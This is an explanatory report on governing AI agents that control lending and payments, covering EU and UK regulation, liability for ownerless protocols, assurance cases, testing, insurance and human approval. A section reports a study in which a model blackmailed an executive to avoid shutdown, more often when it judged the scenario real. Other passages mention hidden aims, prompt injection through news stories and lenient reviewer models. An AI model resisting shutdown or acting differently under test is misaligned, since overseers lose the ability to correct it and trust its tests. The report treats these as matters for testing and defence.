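Cecchetti and colleagues wrote their December 2025 report for the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system. They rank the features of AI that could make such threats worse. The difficulty of monitoring AI comes first, followed by dependence on a few suppliers and the widespread use of similar models, while speed comes fifth.

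Their proposals include adjusting the capital and cash that financial firms must hold, strengthening circuit breakers, and changing central banks' emergency lending. A supervisor might, for example, ask a fund to hold more cash if many of its competitors use the same model, because they may all need to sell on the same day. The supervisor would need to know which funds use which model, and the experiments on herding suggest that even this information would only imperfectly predict who will sell.

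Cecchetti and colleagues also want AI providers and users to have "skin in the game", meaning they bear some of the risk they create. On Aave, this could have meant requiring Chaos Labs to deposit $2 million before its agent went live, enough to cover the borrowers' $1.03 million loss in March. The firm would then have had a stronger reason to test the update. But a small firm might not be able to afford the deposit, which would favour the large suppliers that the committee already worries about.

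Another proposal is to label financial products that use AI. A label might help a customer choose, but it would do little to prevent a run, since someone who knows a fund uses AI still doesn't know when the fund will sell. The committee's other proposals are to change the rules on insider trading and market abuse, and to give supervisors more staff and computing skills. The report says all its proposals need further analysis, and none of them is law.

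### Is Britain waiting too long?

In January 2026 the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee said that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Treasury were exposing consumers and the financial system to serious harm by taking a wait-and-see approach to AI. The committee asked for stress tests designed around AI. It wanted the FCA to explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and how well senior managers must understand the systems they are responsible for. It also said the Treasury should use its power to put critical AI and cloud suppliers under direct supervision.

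The authorities denied that they were waiting. The FCA says existing rules already cover AI, including rules that make named senior managers accountable for their part of a firm. The Bank and the FCA also set up a consortium in May 2025 to study AI in finance with outside experts, according to the Financial Stability Board. A joint group of industry and public bodies has added AI attacks to the scenarios that firms can use to test themselves. In one scenario, a criminal uses AI agents to create fake staff accounts inside a bank and then steal data and money on a large scale.

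The authorities are doing more than "wait and see" suggests, but the description is closer to the truth about new duties, because a consortium and a set of scenarios don't oblige any firm to change its systems. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, has defended doing the research before making rules. This is sensible for something like an AI-specific trading halt, which could do harm if badly designed. It is a poor reason to delay guidance on existing duties, because a senior manager who will answer for an AI system needs to know now what counts as understanding it.

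### A risk agent with no company behind it

All these rules depend on somebody running the system. Suppose anonymous programmers publish a lending protocol and then disappear. Holders of its voting token let an AI risk agent, written by another anonymous programmer, change the protocol's liquidation thresholds. The borrower from the first section lives in the EU and has 10 ether in this protocol as collateral for her $20,000 loan.

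One night, when ether is trading at $2,700, the AI agent misreads a news story and cuts the liquidation threshold from 80% to 70%. This lowers the borrower's debt limit from $21,600 to $18,900. Her debt is now over the limit, so a stranger liquidates part of her collateral, and she wants to know who broke the law.

| Rule | Who has the duties | Why it misses this agent |
|---|---|---|
| EU algorithmic-trading rules | Investment firms trading financial instruments | There is no such firm, and the agent changes loan terms rather than placing orders |
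| US market access rule | Brokers connected to a securities market | No broker is involved |
| US model-risk guidance | Banks | The lender is a pool of users' money |
| FINRA's rules | Its member brokers | The protocol is not a member |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and users of listed systems | The agent judges collateral, not a person's creditworthiness |
| Financial Stability Board's practices | Financial institutions, by choice | There is no board of directors to adopt them |

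The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering the agent. Once the Act's high-risk duties take effect, they might apply to the agent as a credit-scoring system if it set each borrower's limit from her own repayment history. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU when people use a system's output in the EU. But a regulator would still have to find the anonymous programmer or show that the token holders together count as the system's user.

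According to the introduction to MiCA, the EU's law on crypto-assets, services provided in a fully decentralised manner, without any intermediary, should fall outside the law, but it does apply when somebody provides or controls a service, even if part of that service is decentralised. MiCA doesn't define "fully". It also doesn't cover the lending and borrowing of crypto-assets, so finding a company behind a lending protocol would not by itself bring the protocol's loans under MiCA.

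### Looking for people behind the code

When no company exists, courts may look for people who acted together. In 2023 a US federal court held that Ooki DAO, a group of token holders running a trading protocol, was an unincorporated association that could break the law like any other person. It ordered the DAO to pay about $640,000 and to shut down its website. Nobody defended the DAO in court, so the ruling is a weak precedent.

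In 2024 a California judge let a lawsuit go ahead on the theory that Lido's DAO was a general partnership, whose partners can be personally liable for its debts. He was deciding only whether the claims could proceed, and he allowed those against three large investors that had allegedly helped run the DAO and dismissed those against a fourth. Under this approach the borrower could perhaps sue large token holders who had voted for the agent, if she could identify them. Someone who owned a few tokens and never voted would be a much less suitable target.

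Sometimes nobody controls the software that regulators want to act against. A US appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury could not impose sanctions on the unchangeable smart contracts of Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of crypto payments, because nobody could own or control them. People who had worked on the service could still face charges, but nobody can carry out an order to correct a contract that cannot be changed.

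These cases give developers who want to stay outside the law an incentive to remove the emergency powers that protect users. A guardian can stop some attacks on a protocol, but a regulator can find its keyholders and a court can call them controllers. Lawmakers could reduce this incentive by protecting keyholders who only freeze a market in an emergency, and reserving heavier duties for those who can change loan terms or take assets.

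Most real protocols are easier cases than this one. Everyone knew that Chaos Labs ran the agent behind the March liquidations, and the firm accepted responsibility, but the proposed refund was to come from the DAO's treasury. Identifying the responsible firm is therefore not enough unless somebody also has a legal duty to test the agent or pay for its mistakes.

### Do the rules need to mention AI?

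The Financial Stability Board and other international bodies favour technology-neutral rules, which set the same duties whatever kind of program a firm uses. Such rules avoid disputes about what counts as AI. Losing collateral harms a borrower equally whether a bad formula or a neural network caused the loss, and a firm should not be able to escape its duties by calling its model a formula. Neutral rules also need updating less often. The market access rule dates from 2010, and a broker can apply its order limits to a language model without any change to the rule's wording.

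The argument against these rules is that they were written for older programs and rest on assumptions that AI can break. The EU's testing rule is designed for software that changes in distinct steps. Manipulation law often requires intent by a person, and antitrust law often requires an agreement. Rules on a single firm's controls also do little to address a hundred firms whose agents all read the same news. Cecchetti and colleagues add that enforcement often depends on identifying a legally responsible person, and ask how anyone could sanction an algorithm.

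The neutral rules seem adequate for a faulty system at a single firm, if supervisors enforce them and explain how they apply to programs that learn. They are weaker against harm that arises between firms, where the proposals for better data on who uses which models could help most. Regulators could collect this data without a separate legal regime for AI by requiring firms to report any outside model, whatever its type, that many other firms may also use.

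A law about AI would not help the borrower on the ownerless protocol, because it would need a responsible person just as the existing laws do. It would be more practical to place duties on the companies around the protocol. Those that run its website, issue its stablecoins or supply its prices could be required to refuse service to any market that lets software change people's loan terms, unless a named person or firm is responsible for that software. This would give those companies a lot of power over which protocols survive, and people could still use the contracts directly. But most borrowers depend on at least one such company, so it would protect more of them than a duty on an agent's anonymous author.

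## The evidence needed before an AI system controls economic flows

A law can name the person responsible for an AI agent without saying what that person must show before the agent goes live. In several dangerous industries, operators must present an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The EU's trading rules already require tests and a validation report. An assurance case would also explain why the tests justify a particular claim about harm.

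### Where operators already need one

The UK introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). It made them compulsory offshore after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) also lists rail, cars, aviation, medicine and defence among the fields that use them. The duty to produce a safety case comes from law in some fields and from a technical standard or a customer's contract in others.

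The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, tells its inspectors that a safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that a reactor will shut down if its cooling fails. The evidence might be 500 successful tests of the shutdown rods. The argument is the reason tests on a cold reactor are relevant to a hot one, and an ordinary test report can leave that reason out.

Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, says the argument should be indefeasible, meaning that no new information would overturn it. Nobody can be certain that an argument meets this standard, but reviewers can apply it by looking for facts that would change the conclusion.

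A bad safety case can be worse than none. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people who wrote the aircraft's safety case had assumed it was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. *Assurance Case Guidance*, from the SCSC, a UK association of safety engineers, has a chapter on avoiding this kind of bias.

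### A case for an agent that sets lending limits

Suppose a lending protocol wants a language-model agent to set the liquidation threshold for loans against ether. The claim should be that the agent is safe within stated limits, not that it is safe in general. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) treats safety within stated limits as a separate type of claim.

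The agent may set the threshold between 76% and 82% and move it by at most one percentage point a day. It may act only when the ether prices from two oracles are within 1% of each other. A smart contract that the agent cannot change enforces these limits. The overall claim can then be divided into three claims that people can check.

| Claim | Main evidence | What would withdraw approval |
|---|---|---|
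| No update exposes more than $1 million of loans to liquidation | Worst-case analysis, and a simulation before each update | An update that exposes more, or one that went ahead without a simulation |
| If ether falls 40% in a day, depositors lose at most 1% | Replay of past crashes, and simulation with many sellers | Trading in ether becomes thinner than the tests assumed |
| Staff can stop the agent and take over within ten minutes | Unannounced drills | A failed drill, or a shift with nobody on call |

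A reviewer can test the first claim without seeing the agent's code. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 79% multiplies every borrower's health factor by 79 ÷ 80, or 0.9875, so any loan with a health factor currently below about 1.013 would become open to liquidation. With ether at $2,520, this would include the borrower with 10 ether and a $20,000 debt, because her debt limit would drop from $20,160 to $19,908. If $15 million of loans are in that range, the agent can make the claim false with a single permitted update.

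The limits therefore need to change before anyone tests the agent. The contract could reject any update that would expose more than $1 million of loans. It could also set a weekly total, since otherwise the agent could expose $1 million every day. But rejecting a cut protects borrowers at the depositors' expense, because the threshold may stay too loose while the price of ether is falling. One compromise is to announce each cut a day ahead so borrowers can add collateral. The case has to state which group comes first when there is no time to give notice.

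Approval should also cover only one version of the agent, with a specific model, instructions and tools. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that a model update can change the risk even if the limits on the agent's wallet stay the same. If the supplier replaces the model, the agent should go back to only giving advice until someone has repeated the tests.

### Why a clean record proves little

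The agent's owner may reply that it has already made 1,200 updates without a failure. If each update had the same probability p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of such a record would be:

chance of no failures = (1 − p)^1,200

At p = 0.25% this chance is about 5%, and at any higher failure rate it is smaller still. Statisticians therefore call 0.25% the 95% upper bound. A shortcut, the rule of three, gives almost the same answer:

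upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ number of updates without a failure

So the record rules out only failure rates above about one in 400, at the usual confidence level. At that rate, the next 1,200 updates would include three failures on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives exact trial counts for several bounds. The last column below assumes 300 updates a month.

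| Updates without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 10% | 3 days |
| 299 | 1% | 1 month |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 4 months |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 months |
| about 3 million | one in a million | more than 800 years |

Even these bounds hold only if the updates were independent and similar to the ones still to come. Suppose ether fell sharply only twice during the 1,200 updates and the agent coped both times. That gives two trials of how the agent handles crashes, so the upper bound on its failure rate in a crash is 78%. The other updates show mainly that it copes with calm markets.

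The assumption also fails for a new agent, like the one behind the March liquidations, even if the firm's other agents have clean records. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space habitats, makes the general point that adding up the operating time of different designs does not give the stated bound.

Supervision also distorts the record. If a person checked all 1,200 updates before they took effect, the record measures the agent and the person together. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) observes that the operator needs to know how often the agent would fail without review. Counting each of the reviewer's corrections as a failure would help, although the reviewer may have missed some errors.

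It may also be unclear what counts as a failure. Chaos Labs and LlamaRisk disagreed about whether the interest-rate cuts in February were a mistake. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) recommends that assessors who are unsure which failures occurred use the reading of the record that gives the least confidence in the system. For a lending agent, that would mean counting disputed updates as failures.

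Aircraft engineers face the same problem. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) gives a target of less than one failure per billion flight hours for each key component, which is too many hours to test directly. Engineers therefore rely partly on separate barriers. If an agent proposes a harmful update 1% of the time and a separate check misses 1% of those, the combined rate is one in 10,000. It is much easier to support the two 1% rates with tests than to test the combined rate directly.

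That multiplication assumes the check is no less reliable on updates the agent gets wrong than on other updates. *R-BED* gives the range when nobody knows how two failures are related. Two controls that each fail 1% of the time could fail together anywhere from 0% to 1% of the time. If the agent and its checker run on the same language model or read the same oracle, the true rate may be closer to 1% than to 0%.

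### Testing against past crises and the worst case

Since the record is so weak, most of the evidence has to come from tests designed to make the agent fail. The cheapest is replay, in which testers feed the agent the prices, trading volumes and news of a past crisis, hour by hour, and see what it would have done. An agent that fails a replay is not ready, but passing means less because recorded prices do not react to the agent's actions. If the agent would have caused extra liquidations during a crash, the recording does not include their effect on the price.

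A language model may also have been trained on accounts of the crisis that include when ether recovered. Testers can change the names, dates and price levels, but a famous crash may still be recognisable from its shape. In any case, the next crisis will differ from all recorded ones. CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026) cites research in which portfolios built by language models did well in stable markets and worse in volatile ones.

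Before each action, a program can simulate the proposed update by applying it to a private copy of the current blockchain and counting the loans that would become open to liquidation. This is probably the most useful of these tests for the effort it takes, and it would have caught the March error. But if the oracle is wrong, the copy contains the same wrong price. Prices can also move between the simulation and the update, so the contract should repeat the count when it makes the change. The simulation cannot show how borrowers and traders will respond afterwards.

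Worst-case analysis, as in the calculation with the 79% threshold, does not require predicting the agent's behaviour. But it covers only the harms that the reviewer thought to calculate, and it can miss the combined effect of several changes. If one agent lowers the threshold from 80% to 79% while another lowers the accepted price of the collateral by 1%, health factors fall by about 2.2%, even though each agent stays within its own limits.

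### Attackers, other agents and outside reviewers

Adversarial testing means paying people to make the agent fail. They might plant instructions in a news story, report a hack that never happened, or push up the price of ether on a small exchange that an oracle reads. One successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, but a thousand failed attempts show only that those attacks did not work. The rule of three does not apply to these results because it assumes ordinary cases drawn at random, whereas an attacker searches for the one input in a million that works and then uses it every time.

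Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that testers also usually attack one agent at a time. They estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study the failures of interacting agents full-time. A multi-agent simulation would put the lending agent in a market with simulated borrowers, liquidators and rival agents to show whether its updates set off a run. Project Logos is building something similar for portfolio managers. Such a simulation is better at revealing dangers than at ruling them out, because its results depend on how realistic the simulated traders are.

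Having a second agent review the first agent's work is a weaker safeguard than it looks. According to the CFA Institute article, studies find that language models tend to endorse the work they review, particularly when both agents use the same underlying model.

Independent access to code and logs lets someone other than the owner check all this. Kurshan and colleagues propose making independent auditors a separate layer of oversight, alongside the firm and its regulator. The auditors can sign a confidentiality agreement, so the owner need not publish the code. They can learn almost everything about a formula from its code. With a language model, they would see billions of numbers that mean little to a reader, and would learn more by running the same case a hundred times and comparing the answers.

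The logs should record the instruction, the data and tools the agent used, the version of the model and the limits in force at the time. Even a large log can lack the evidence needed to answer a particular question about a decision. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents' records, tests whether that evidence is sufficient. For example, if a log shows a change from 8% to 6.5% but not whether a person or a program chose the new figure, a reviewer cannot tell from it who was responsible.

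The last kind of evidence is a rehearsed shutdown. Someone turns the agent off without warning on a working day, and staff run the market by hand until the next morning. The drill shows how long stopping takes, who has the keys, and whether anyone still knows how to choose a threshold. It has to be repeated because people lose skills they don't use. Staff also need a safe set of fallback values ready to load, because pausing the agents in March left the bad update in force.

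A drill in a quiet market is much easier than a real emergency. Testers could make the drill more realistic by giving staff conflicting prices and many complaints at once, but they can't reproduce the fear of losing $100 million.

### Models that behave differently when tested

All tests rely on the system acting the same way in use, but software has sometimes behaved differently when tested. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained code that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test lasted. Programmers wrote that code on purpose, but a language model can detect signs of a test without anyone having designed it to.

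Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, put models in a fictional company where an executive planned to shut the model down and the model could blackmail him to prevent it. In one version, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the cases where it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

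The scenario was artificial and had nothing to do with lending. The researchers also did not control which conclusion the model reached, so other differences between the cases may explain part of the gap. But the gap is large enough to undermine any test that a model can recognise. Kurshan and colleagues raise the more serious possibility that a model could hide its real aims from its testers. A model without hidden aims could also mislead them by being more careful when details such as made-up names and round balances suggest a test.

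A good way to make a test hard for an agent to distinguish from actual use is to run it in shadow mode, where it receives live data and proposes updates that nobody carries out. The inputs are real, and if the instructions are also the same as in actual use, the agent has few clues that it is being tested. Testers can later compare its live decisions with its shadow decisions in similar conditions. Shadow mode cannot show how the market would have reacted to the agent's updates, and it may have to run for years before it includes a crash.

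### How much evidence for how much authority

An agent that only gives advice does not need all of these tests, so the table matches the evidence needed to what the system is allowed to do. It is a synthesis of the cases and proposals discussed so far, and no regulator has adopted it.

| What the system may do | Evidence before it starts | Who should approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Advise a person who decides | Replay of past crises, and records of how often people reject its advice | The firm's risk staff |
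| Use its owner's money within fixed limits | The same, plus adversarial testing, shadow mode and a rehearsed shutdown | Risk staff who did not build it |
| Change other people's terms within fixed limits | All of the above, plus worst-case analysis, simulation before each change, multi-agent simulation, independent access to code and logs, and money set aside for compensation | An outside reviewer who can refuse |
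| Change other people's terms without fixed limits, or widen its own limits | None of these tests would be enough | Nobody |

The biggest step is from the second row to the third, because from there on the people who bear the losses did not choose the system. The last row is strict because worst-case analysis needs limits. Without limits, the case would rest on predicting what the agent will do, and the tests cannot support such predictions for rare events.

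### Paying for failures

Evidence can reduce the chance of a failure, but it doesn't refund a borrower after one. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, April 2026) presents the Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for holding money and paying compensation when an agent does a job badly.

For a job such as writing a report, the customer risks only the fee. A third party or a program holds the fee in escrow until an evaluator decides whether the work meets the agreed terms. The fee then goes to the agent's provider if the work meets them, or back to the customer if it doesn't.

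Escrow is not enough when the agent needs the customer's money to do the job. In the paper's example, a customer wants to change $10 into Canadian dollars. An underwriter takes on the risk, charging the customer a $0.20 premium and requiring the provider to put up $1 as collateral. If the agent loses the whole $10 in a way the policy covers, the customer gets $1 from the collateral and $9 from the underwriter. If the customer refuses the premium or the provider refuses the collateral, the job can go ahead only if a person accepts the full risk.

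The underwriter sets the premium from the part of the loss that it would have to pay:

premium = estimated chance of failure × (amount at risk − collateral) × (1 + margin)

A premium of $0.20 on $9 breaks even if about one job in 45 fails. If the real rate is one in 20, the underwriter loses an average of $0.25 on each job.

Hua and colleagues tested the scheme with 5,000 simulated jobs, using an invented average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter knew each job's true risk and added no margin, customers' average losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter ended $1,412 in debt. Such a premium breaks even only on average, so a few large losses can ruin the underwriter. A 10% margin left it with $3,419. With a 100% margin, the share of jobs insured fell from 45% to 13%, and customers' average losses fell by only 24%.

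High uptake was a poor sign of financial health. When the underwriter wrongly rated every job as safe, its cover was free and 82% of jobs had it, but the underwriter lost $67,483. Hua and colleagues conclude that estimating the risk is harder than moving the money. In *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, Lichtenberg's (2026) Fortune report on the paper, the founder of the start-up t54 described it as a first step. The start-up publishes the standard's code and employs two of the paper's authors.

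The standard in its present form is a poor fit for a lending agent because it protects the customer who orders the job. On a lending protocol, that customer would be the DAO, while the people who lose collateral are borrowers who are not party to the agreement. To protect them, the agreement would have to name them as beneficiaries and define wrongful liquidation precisely enough for an evaluator to recognise it.

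### When many agents fail together

Every simulated job succeeded or failed independently, so the experiment left out what insurers fear most, which is many failures at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents for $100,000 each, and each has a 1% chance of failing in a year. The insurer expects ten claims, worth $1 million. If it holds $3 million in premiums and reserves, it can pay 30 claims, and it will almost never need more if failures are independent.

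Now suppose that all 1,000 agents use the same model, and that each year there is a 1% chance that a faulty update makes them all fail. The average cost is still $1 million a year, but in a year when they all fail, claims come to $100 million and the insurer can pay only 3% of them. In other years it receives no claims, so its record looks excellent until it collapses.

The real industry is structured much like this. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Each supplier offers several models, and many developers keep a backup from another supplier, which reduces the risk somewhat. Insurers have so far protected themselves by setting low limits, in the tens of millions of dollars, and excluding losses from widespread failures at a model's supplier. These terms keep insurers solvent but may leave customers without cover in the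 most serious crises.

Trout works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, and several co-authors work for insurers, so they have a commercial interest in this market growing. They concede that private insurers could not cover the largest disasters, and suggest catastrophe bonds and government support. An insurer could also limit how many of its customers depend on the same model, or charge more as that number grows.

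Their best argument for insurance is about evidence rather than compensation. An insurer loses money if it accepts a bad assurance case, so it has a reason to inspect the agent properly. They note that by the 1970s insurers rated the risk of nuclear accidents quite accurately despite having very little data, and they partly credit on-site inspections and dedicated engineers.

### When to ask a person first

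Human approval can prevent harm that compensation would only address afterwards. Gong proposes requiring approval based on risk. An agent could make a small payment to a known data supplier by itself, but it would need approval before paying someone new, sending an unusual amount, changing a wallet's permissions or making a trade with a large effect. A severe anomaly would suspend its authority.

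This also saves time. Checking 300 updates a month at five minutes each would take 25 hours. If 3% needed approval, a reviewer could spend half an hour on each of the nine. The agent should not choose those nine by itself, since an agent that has misread the situation may also misjudge the risk. Gong also suggests sending unusually confident decisions in unclear situations to a person, because manipulation can make an agent appear certain.

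*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* examines a rule that lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals. Ten is far too few, because the agent's true failure rate could still be as high as 25.9%. Showing that the rate is at most 0.5% takes about 600 clean approvals, and an agent that fails at that rate would still have a 99.3% chance of at least one failure in its next 1,000 unattended actions. A good record can therefore justify fewer checks on small actions, but not on actions that could ruin someone.

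When an assistant agent acts for the customer, the Agentic Risk Standard instead lets the money move once the assistant and either the customer or the underwriter have approved. The underwriter may be more careful than the customer because it would have to pay for a failure, but it has no reason to care about losses the policy excludes.

Kurshan and colleagues would reduce an agent's autonomy when conditions become riskier, so that more decisions go to people in a crisis. This makes sense for an agent that has only worked in calm markets, but it sends people the most decisions when they have the least time. The lending agent's limits should therefore specify what happens if nobody answers. If a cut to the threshold would expose borrowers, it is reasonable to keep the old threshold, whereas a pause on new loans could take effect at once and stay in place until a person lifts it.
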